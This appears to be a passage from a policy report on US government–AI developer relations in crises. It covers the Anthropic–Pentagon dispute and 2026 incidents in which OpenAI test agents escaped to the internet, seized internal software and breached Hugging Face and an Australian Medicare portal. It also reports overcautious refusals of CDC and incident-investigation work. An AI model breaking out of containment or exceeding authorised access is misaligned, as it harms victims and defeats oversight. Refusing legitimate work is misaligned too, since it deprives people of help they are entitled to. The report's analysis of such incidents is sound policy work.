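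None of these bodies would run a response. The Defense Policy Board has no power to command troops or conduct operations, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *China hawks, tech investors and former lawmakers*. The Secretary of Energy sits on the NSC, and his advisory board includes Nvidia's vice president for AI infrastructure, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces Newly Appointed Members* (2026). But the advisory board meets once a quarter, too rarely to help with an attack that unfolds within a week. In a crisis, these appointments would matter mainly because a member may know which official to call and may get through.

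### Who gets the access?

Access is uneven even among companies. PCAST's first members included neither Musk nor Altman (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*), and nobody on the list was from Anthropic. If an OpenAI or Anthropic model escaped, a president who turned to that council for help would find several people who sell chips and cloud services but nobody who had worked on the model. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all represented at the White House. Access that depends on invitations can change within months, and a developer that is out of favour when a crisis begins may be the one with the information the government needs.

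Civil society has less access than companies, and on worse terms. Trump said the Super Intelligence Force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But its four named members are all government officials, and the White House's account of the December meeting mentions only companies. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the government has also dismissed hundreds of volunteer expert advisers since Trump took office.

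The Defense Policy Board is an exception, since its members include a fellow of the Heritage Foundation and a policy director at the Conservative Partnership Institute, both conservative non-profits. These appointments show that an organisation can get a seat without owning computers or training models. They also suggest that sharing the administration's politics helps. Choosing members for their politics is a poor way to learn what groups such as nurses' unions and food banks know.

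### Should outsiders have a seat?

The best argument for a seat is that officials would get better facts in time to use them. In Robot Insurgency, an engineer who recognised the attacking agents as her company's own might have settled within minutes whether China was to blame. An engineer could also stop officials from ordering something impossible, such as a recall of an open-weight model.

A seat might also speed up the response. Executives who heard the discussion would know what the government wanted and why, and could begin work before a written order passed through several departments.

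Civil society has its own claim to a seat. Two of the Robot Insurgency groups disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some players saw a case for something like civil defence, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. An official from a firefighters' union or a disaster charity would probably know more than a cabinet secretary about how frightened people behave and which instructions they follow.

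The obvious objection to giving companies a seat is self-interest. Suppose the committee is considering whether to suspend every copy of a developer's model because one copy has escaped. The developer would lose most of its income and might face lawsuits, while a rival on the committee would gain customers. These interests could bias their advice even if both companies are honest. The developer may sincerely believe that the escaped copy is a special case, and the rival may just as sincerely disagree.

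Competition also makes it hard to include companies. A company at the meeting might learn about weaknesses in a competitor's security or the results of secret tests on that competitor's models. Inviting every developer would spread the secrets further, and inviting only one would give it an unfair advantage. With civil society, it is hard to choose whom to invite because no organisation speaks for all of it. A campaign to halt AI development and a patients' group hoping for new drugs, neither of them elected, might give the President opposite advice.

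These objections rule out a voting seat. The engineer who recognises her company's agents and the executive who can begin a shutdown are equally useful with or without a vote. A vote would add only the power to block a decision, which is what the objections are about. The objections are weaker against a formal role without a vote, because the realistic alternative is often a private telephone call to an official. Self-interested advice does less damage when every official hears it and is told what the adviser stands to gain.

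### Advisers who inform but do not vote

The Principals Committee already has the government's own experts attend as advisers. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, for example, advises the committee without a vote, though he knows more about military operations than most of the people voting. An AI expert could do the same. The President could create the role by amending his memorandum, and could avoid some of the legal difficulties by making the expert a government employee with a clearance.

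California is trying a version of this at state level. In June 2026, two AI specialists began work inside state agencies (CCST, 2026). The California Council on Science and Technology, a non-profit that the state legislature voted to establish in 1988, employs them and places them in the agencies by agreement. This arrangement is meant to keep their advice independent while giving them access to senior staff. One of them, Michael Chen, previously worked at METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. He advises the Governor's Office of Emergency Services on serious AI incidents, cyber defence and the risks of models that developers use internally.

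The arrangement deals fairly well with self-interest. Chen's salary does not depend on whether a particular model stays on the market, and officials can ask him whether a developer's explanation makes sense. His independence is limited, though, because the field is small and he previously advised leading developers on managing catastrophic risks. He also reports to the commander of the state's cybersecurity centre, some way below the governor. In a fast crisis, his advice might have to pass through people who understood it less well.

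An independent adviser can't supply everything a developer could. Someone who left a testing organisation months ago may know how AI agents tend to behave but not what a particular agent did last night. The adviser also can't stop a server or suspend a customer's account. The committee would still need the developer, but could treat it as a court treats a witness. It could connect the company's engineers by a secure line, question them with the adviser's help, and end the call before deliberating. This would limit what the company learned about its competitors, although the questions might reveal a good deal.

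The adviser would have some unelected power too, because officials who do not understand a model may accept the adviser's description of it and view of which options are realistic. Using two advisers with different backgrounds would make disagreements visible but take more time. There is little evidence yet on whether any of this would improve a decision, but a tabletop exercise could test it cheaply. The organisers would give one group of players an independent adviser, another a developer's executive and a third no adviser, then compare how long each group took to identify the attacker and how often it was right.

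## Would a developer put national security first?

An official who questions a developer's engineers in a crisis is relying on the company to share the government's aims. Often it would, since a company would want to stop a model that had escaped, and its executives would want to prevent a pandemic. But a company may share the government's aim and still be unwilling to pay for it, or may disagree about what would make the country safer. Egan and colleagues argue that private firms lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentives to manage AI's risks in the national interest.

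### Why a company's interests differ from the state's

The most obvious conflict is that a developer loses income and customers when it suspends a model. Its shareholders may object too. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market listing according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and most of them presumably bought the shares to make money.

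Competition gives a developer more to lose by being cautious. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains opposing views on how much this matters. Miles Brundage argues that fierce rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the possible damage grows as models become more capable. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which countries can't tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. If she is right, a company that refuses to slow down is not necessarily harming its country. But her argument depends on openness, and companies in a close race have good reasons to hide their progress.

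A developer also has customers and staff in many countries. The US government might ask it to cut off users abroad, or to give American agencies something that its European customers would resent. But companies sometimes give up foreign revenue without being ordered to. In September 2025, Anthropic said it would stop serving majority Chinese-owned companies. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

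Employees can be harder to persuade than customers. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If researchers resigned over an order during a crisis, the company would have fewer people able to carry it out.

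Liability can make a company more careful or more secretive. A company that may have to pay damages has a reason to test its model thoroughly. But if it gives officials a full account in the first hour after something goes wrong, that account may become evidence in a lawsuit, so its lawyers may want to wait until the facts are certain. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so a start-up worth $10 billion stands to lose the same amount whether its model does $10 billion of damage or $500 billion. Concern for reputation can also make a company more careful or more secretive, since customers want a safe supplier but may leave one that admits to a dangerous fault.

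The founders' beliefs can override all of this. Anthropic told a court that giving up certain limits on the use of its models would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A founder who thinks a use is wrong, or a model unsafe, may refuse a government's request even if that badly hurts the company. Such beliefs are probably the hardest motive for a government to plan around, because a bigger contract may not change them.

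### An invented example

A calculation with invented figures shows how a company could knowingly take a risk that is bad for its country. Suppose pausing the release of a model would cost a developer $2 billion in lost income. The pause would remove a 2 percent chance of a disaster that does $500 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear $5 billion through lawsuits and lost business.

| | The developer | Society as a whole |
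|---|---|---|
| Harm borne if the disaster happens | $5 billion | $500 billion |
| Expected saving from the pause (2 percent of that harm) | $0.1 billion | $10 billion |
| Cost of the pause | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Chance of disaster at which a pause would break even | 40 percent | 0.4 percent |

A developer that cares only about money will not spend $2 billion on a pause to save $0.1 billion, even though the pause would leave society $8 billion better off. It pauses only if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of disaster that the pause removes, *L* is the harm the developer would bear and *C* is the cost of the pause. With these figures, *L* would have to exceed $2 billion ÷ 0.02, or $100 billion, which is 20 times what the developer expects to bear.

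The last row of the table shows how wide the disagreement can be. If the pause removes a 0.4 to 40 percent chance of disaster, it is worthwhile for society but not for the developer. Better information about the risk would not end the disagreement unless the risk turned out to be extremely high or very low.

The calculation depends on the 2 percent figure, which nobody can measure. An executive who thought the true figure was 0.2 percent would conclude that even society was better off without the pause, while an official who thought it was 5 percent would consider it reckless not to pause, although both might be equally public-spirited. The calculation also ignores risk aversion. A 2 percent chance of losing $500 billion has the same expected value as a certain loss of $10 billion, but most governments would pay more than $10 billion to avoid that risk.

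If a rival is about to release a similar model, a pause by one developer might remove only a quarter of the risk, or 0.5 percentage points. Society's expected saving would then fall to $2.5 billion, only slightly more than the $2 billion cost, and the developer would have a financial reason to pause only if it expected to bear at least $400 billion of the harm. However, some of the developer's lost income would go to the rival, so the cost to society would be less than $2 billion. Customers, perhaps including people who defend networks against attack, would also go without a useful product during the pause.

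Executives also live in the country they might damage, and many of them care about the country for its own sake. The example shows what a developer might have to sacrifice to do the right thing, but only real decisions can show whether it would make that sacrifice.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

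The change fits the example with the rival. A pause by one company does less good if others carry on, and might do harm if it leaves the least careful developer in the lead. This is a reasonable argument, but every developer can make it. Each may correctly judge that stopping alone would achieve little, so none stops, even if all would accept a pause that bound everyone.

The condition also matters more in a crisis than it might seem to in a policy document. If a government called Anthropic to ask for a voluntary pause, it should expect the company to ask what OpenAI and Google were doing. Anthropic could answer sooner if the government had already called the other two.

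However, Anthropic does not always give up its commitments when they become hard to keep. On the day the new policy took effect, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give up two other commitments at a meeting with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill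 without a person making the decision.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous lethal weapons and on surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to cover. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable.

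At the meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

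Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

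Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. It said the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", many times the value of its Pentagon agreement. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with concerns.

| Measure | What the courts decided |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Unlawful (California, August 27) |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Unlawful (California, August 27) |
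| Supply chain designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Unlawful (California, August 27) |
| Supply chain designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Upheld 2–1 (D.C. Circuit, September 25) |

In the California case, Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process. The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but it backed away from much of that argument after Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Judge Lin also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

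The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, considered the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon thought it had paid for, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, because the law concerned what Anthropic did, not why. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it.

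Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the majority extended a law aimed at hostile foreigners to, in principle, every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

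The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Anthropic's products, according to ETV Bharat. Anthropic asked for the rehearing on October 13, and the government opposed it on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

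The Pentagon has not softened its position on Anthropic. On November 20, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because the company's terms ruled out things the department needed. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

### Who was right about security?

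Michael told the California court that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. The Pentagon's worry about this was reasonable, because an officer facing an incoming missile attack could not wait for an executive to answer the phone. Amodei has disputed that the company wanted a part in such decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying that the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

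Restrictions built into a model can also hinder government work by accident. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it and other companies to fix the problem. Nobody produced evidence that the refusals were malicious. But refusals that are a nuisance in a normal year could delay the response by days in a pandemic like the one in RAND's Viral Uplift exercise.

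These worries are good reasons to negotiate better terms, test a model in advance or buy from someone else, but they do not explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department. The government's behaviour also weakens its claim that the danger was intolerable. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting that Freedom Bunker cites.

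On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. In a future crisis, a developer that disagreed with the government might eventually win in court, but the sanctions could remain in force until the crisis was over.

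### Restricted releases

Less than six weeks after the sanctions, Anthropic was helping the government with a different security problem. On April 7, 2026, it announced Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity project that used Mythos Preview, the model it was withholding from public release. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that it had briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model. It later gave government partners access and paid for work to protect critical software. News reports at around the same time said the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos.

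In May, Michael distinguished this from the quarrel over Claude, calling Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. A company and a government can evidently cooperate while suing and sanctioning each other, at least when both want the same thing.

OpenAI also restricted a powerful model. On September 1 it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk under its own safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra to customers, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The company has also paused some training and shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

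Both companies gave up sales, which counts against the view that developers will release anything profitable. But a restricted release is much cheaper than a pause. In the invented example, a restriction that removed three-quarters of the risk would save the developer an expected $75 million, so even a purely selfish company would accept it if it cost less than that. The chosen customers may pay well, and a reputation for responsibility may attract others. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the restraint was motivated by conscience rather than profit.

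It may not matter much to officials whether a developer restricts a model for national security or commercial reasons, as long as both favor the restriction. It would matter if the restriction became expensive for the developer, for example because a competitor had released an equally capable model to everyone.

### Two earlier crises

Private companies made decisions of this kind well before the current generation of AI. On May 7, 2021, criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplied about 45 percent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. They locked its data and demanded a ransom. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told a Senate committee that an employee found the ransom note shortly before 5 a.m. and that by 6:10 the company had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline. The company wanted to keep the attack from spreading to the equipment that controlled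 the flow of fuel.

The shutdown lasted about five days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of filling stations ran out of fuel. Whether or not the precaution was necessary, employees of a private company had made a decision affecting much of the country's fuel supply before most officials were awake. Colonial acted to protect its own equipment, but the public suffered much of the disruption. An AI developer that abruptly switched off a model used by hospitals could cause a similar problem while believing it was acting responsibly.

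Blount also decided to pay the ransom, about $4.4 million, although the FBI advises victims not to. He told the senators it was the right choice for the country because it might get the fuel moving sooner. The ransom was also cheap compared with a longer shutdown. The incentive model fits this decision better than it fits the shutdown, because most of the harm from encouraging more attacks would fall on other companies. The Justice Department later recovered a little over half the money.

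Ukraine's armed forces came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, after Russia's invasion in February 2022. Later that year Ukraine asked Musk to turn on coverage near Crimea so that it could send explosive sea drones against the Russian fleet, and he refused. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) at first said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch the service off, but Isaacson corrected this to say that it had already been off there.

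Musk said that he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war, and that American sanctions prevented the company from serving Crimea without the government's approval. In July 2025 Reuters reported that he had ordered an actual shutdown of service in another part of Ukraine during a counteroffensive in September 2022. SpaceX disputed the report.

Musk's refusal over Crimea had no obvious commercial motive. He feared that the attack could lead to nuclear war, and many American officials were also worried about escalation, so it is not clear that he was acting against American interests. It is more troubling that Musk was the one who made this judgement. Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's head of policy, told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had thought it important to treat Musk like a statesman because of Musk's influence over the matter. That year the Pentagon signed its own contract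 for Starlink in Ukraine, which gave it a more formal say in the service.

### When a refusal protects the public

A company that disagrees with a government is not necessarily failing to put national security first, because the government may misjudge what national security requires. Officials can be wrong about the facts, as American leaders were about Iraq's weapons in 2003. They may also define security in a way that leaves out some of the people they are supposed to protect, or confuse the country's interests with their own party's.

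The telephone company Qwest offers a useful precedent. USA Today reported in 2006 that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NSA had asked Qwest for its customers' call records without a court order, and that Qwest had refused because it doubted the request was legal. In 2014 a federal privacy board examined the collection of Americans' call records, which a court had by then approved. The board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Qwest's refusal had probably protected its customers' privacy with little or no loss of safety.

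Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance rests on a similar concern. An "all lawful uses" clause protects the public only as well as the law does, and a government could lawfully buy data about millions of people and have an AI model search it in ways no legislature had considered. The limit on autonomous weapons differs because it is partly a technical judgement, and Anthropic knows more about Claude's failures than the Pentagon does. If Claude would confuse soldiers with civilians, refusing to let it choose targets protects the armed forces too.

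The counterargument is that nobody elected Amodei or Musk, and a company can refuse for a bad reason as easily as a good one. This is a strong argument against letting a company control what the government does by other means. It is a weaker argument against letting a company decline to take part, because officials can then look elsewhere, explain publicly why they think the company is wrong, or ask Congress to change the law.

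The harm from a refusal therefore depends largely on whether the government has an alternative. Hegseth could tell Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and a rival's model could do much of what he wanted from Claude. If Claude had escaped and was attacking power companies, those suppliers could help defend the networks but could not give him Anthropic's records of what the model had done. Withholding those records to avoid a lawsuit would be much harder to justify than refusing to let a model fire a weapon.

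## What did developers do when their systems caused real incidents in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers without being asked to. The damage was small compared with anything in RAND's exercises, but the companies had to decide whom to tell, how soon to tell them and what to switch off. OpenAI's response is the best documented, because the company published a long technical report on one breach and answered questions about another at a parliamentary hearing.

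### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking test and looking for the answers. OpenAI had several chances to stop them earlier. In late May, about six weeks before the breach, an internal team noticed that an agent had reached the internet without permission and was exchanging messages with other agents, according to OpenAI's technical report. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

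A second alert, on July 5, was harder to dismiss because agents had gained administrator control of a piece of OpenAI's internal software. Staff took the software offline, repaired it, and restarted the tests on July 7. The next day the agents found another way onto the internet. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July 5 incident had not known that agents were using a shared message board, although another team had seen signs of it in May.

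These were among several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The June decision is easier to excuse than the July one, because a large company receives many alerts and most are presumably harmless. By July 5, OpenAI knew that its agents had seized control of its software, but it still resumed the tests within two days. It later concluded that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It had left those safeguards out of the tests to measure everything the models could do.

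According to the blogger Dubach, the agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on July 11, and the company cut off their access on July 13. On July 16, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement. The company did not know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. After a new alert on July 19, OpenAI's staff investigated further, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these logins and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies compared their findings and concluded that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced this on July 21, according to Axios' *OpenAI says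 Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Identifying the attacker therefore took nine days from the start of the breach, even though the victim and the developer already did business together and were willing to share evidence. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted to identify their attackers within hours. If the victim had been a rival developer or a company in a hostile country, it might have been much slower to share what it knew.

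OpenAI went public within a day of making the connection. This is a weak sign of candour, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI. The technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 is a stronger sign, because it includes the on-call staff's advice of June 27 and other embarrassing details that an outsider would have struggled to discover. OpenAI also let METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, investigate how the agents had behaved. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been "no malicious intent", but the affair raised questions about liability, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

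Shutting down the models took longer than identifying them. OpenAI began to stop the hacking tests soon after the alert on July 19. By July 23 its staff had reported shutting down all work on the family of models mainly responsible and had locked away the weights. On July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack. On July 29, six days after the staff's report, it shut down another version from the same family that the earlier sweep had missed. OpenAI had this difficulty even though it owned the machines and wanted the models off, and copies on servers rented by a stranger would be much harder to find.

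In its own investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This let it finish in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. A government that used commercial models to investigate an attack could face the same refusals unless it had arranged suitable access beforehand.

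### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 18 (early on June 19 in Canberra), an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The officials who run Medicare did not know about the break-in, so OpenAI could probably have kept quiet.

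OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in August while reviewing billions of earlier training and test runs in response to the Hugging Face affair. Its security team had recorded the incident by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. Four weeks later, on September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The email was five paragraphs long, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on Guardian reporting.

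The Australian government then lost more time. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and read the email on the afternoon of September 11. On September 15, its cybersecurity staff confirmed the weakness and notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute first heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing, but according to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia did not ask for details until September 22.

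OpenAI could have disclosed the breach earlier, through a more senior channel. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, early in September, about a week before the email. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Marles, Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it, which would mean that the news had not reached him three weeks after his staff recorded it.

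Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 23 and told Altman of "Australia's extreme concern" (Zimmermann, 2026, *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*). He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The released messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to. OpenAI apologised on September 29 and agreed to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary committee (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*).

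### What OpenAI told the hearing

Kwon appeared in Sydney on October 6. Altman had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Kwon apologised and gave two reasons for the delay. He said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to anyone, and that its staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and so looked for technical people to tell, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

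Both reasons are believable. Someone who finds a flaw in a stranger's website normally writes to the address provided for reporting flaws, and OpenAI's staff seem to have followed that custom. The custom suits a researcher who has found a flaw but not exploited it. OpenAI's agent had already used the flaw to get in and take files, so the owner's senior staff needed to know quickly.

Waiting for more facts also left other people at risk. The weakness in the portal was still there when Services Australia tested it in mid-September, so anyone else who found it could have used it during the five weeks after OpenAI recorded the breach. A two-line warning in August would have been enough for the agency to take the portal offline. Kwon accepted this point in general terms, telling the committee that it is "better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue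 agents by Australian inquiry*).

He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI's decision to report it is the best evidence of candour in the record, because a company that cared only about its reputation would have had a strong reason to say nothing, even at the risk of an employee leaking the story. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. In Australia, the agents had obtained data from at least five federal and state government websites.

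OpenAI's procedures seem to have improved. In the week before the hearing, the company warned the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, which Kwon credited to new monitoring that raises an alarm while a model is still in training. But OpenAI was preparing to face a parliamentary committee at the time, so the warning is weak evidence of how the company will behave once it is under less scrutiny.

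### Anthropic's disclosures

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations. The breaches occurred in misconfigured tests and dated back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In one breach, malicious software that the Mythos 5 model had published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, Reuters reported.

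Anthropic also gave evidence in Sydney. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said the company had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" after the Hugging Face breach and found no case involving Australian government websites. The committee had to take his word for the result. Such searches are also expensive. OpenAI said its own review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 specialised chips and cost more than $500,000 a day.

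### How long each step took

The table sets out the main dates for the three disclosures.

| Step | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Three organisations (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | July 11–13 | June 18 | From April |
| Developer knew its own agents were involved | July 20 | By August 12 | By July 30 |
| Containment | Hugging Face cut off access on July 13; OpenAI shut down the models between July 20 and 29 | Services Australia was repairing the portal by September 14 | – |
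| Developer told the victim | July 20 | September 10 | – |
| Government learned of it | By July 16, from Hugging Face | September 10, from OpenAI | – |
| Public learned of it | July 16, from Hugging Face; July 21, from OpenAI | September 23, from the prime minister | July 30, from Anthropic |
| From first breach to first public disclosure | 5 days | 97 days | About three to four months |

The 97 days in the Medicare case divide into three parts. For about 55 days, nobody knew about the breach. OpenAI then knew for 29 days before it told anyone in the Australian government, and Albanese told the public 13 days later. A legal duty to report within, say, three days would have cut the 29 days to three but would not have shortened the first 55. Better monitoring inside the company might have caught the breach nearly two months earlier.

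Hugging Face noticed its intruders itself, so it learned of its breach far sooner than Services Australia, which had not noticed its own. When victims don't notice an intrusion, how soon they find out may depend almost entirely on when the developer searches its own records. OpenAI and Anthropic both searched theirs after the Hugging Face breach, which uncovered at least one intrusion that the victim had not noticed.

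### What the companies stopped

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let individual projects resume after checking them. On August 18 it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. OpenAI said it had used the pause to strengthen and test its research environments. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

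During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products for customers, according to Fortune (2026). The Hugging Face breach was one reason for the pause. Another was early evidence of the hacking ability that would lead OpenAI to restrict GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The new security standards caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it restarted its largest run on August 28.

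One of the August changes dealt with the mistake of June 27, when on-call staff let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is a false alarm. The rule is sensible, but it depends on employees being willing to halt an expensive training run in the middle of the night on incomplete evidence.

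Anthropic said in an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had also halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

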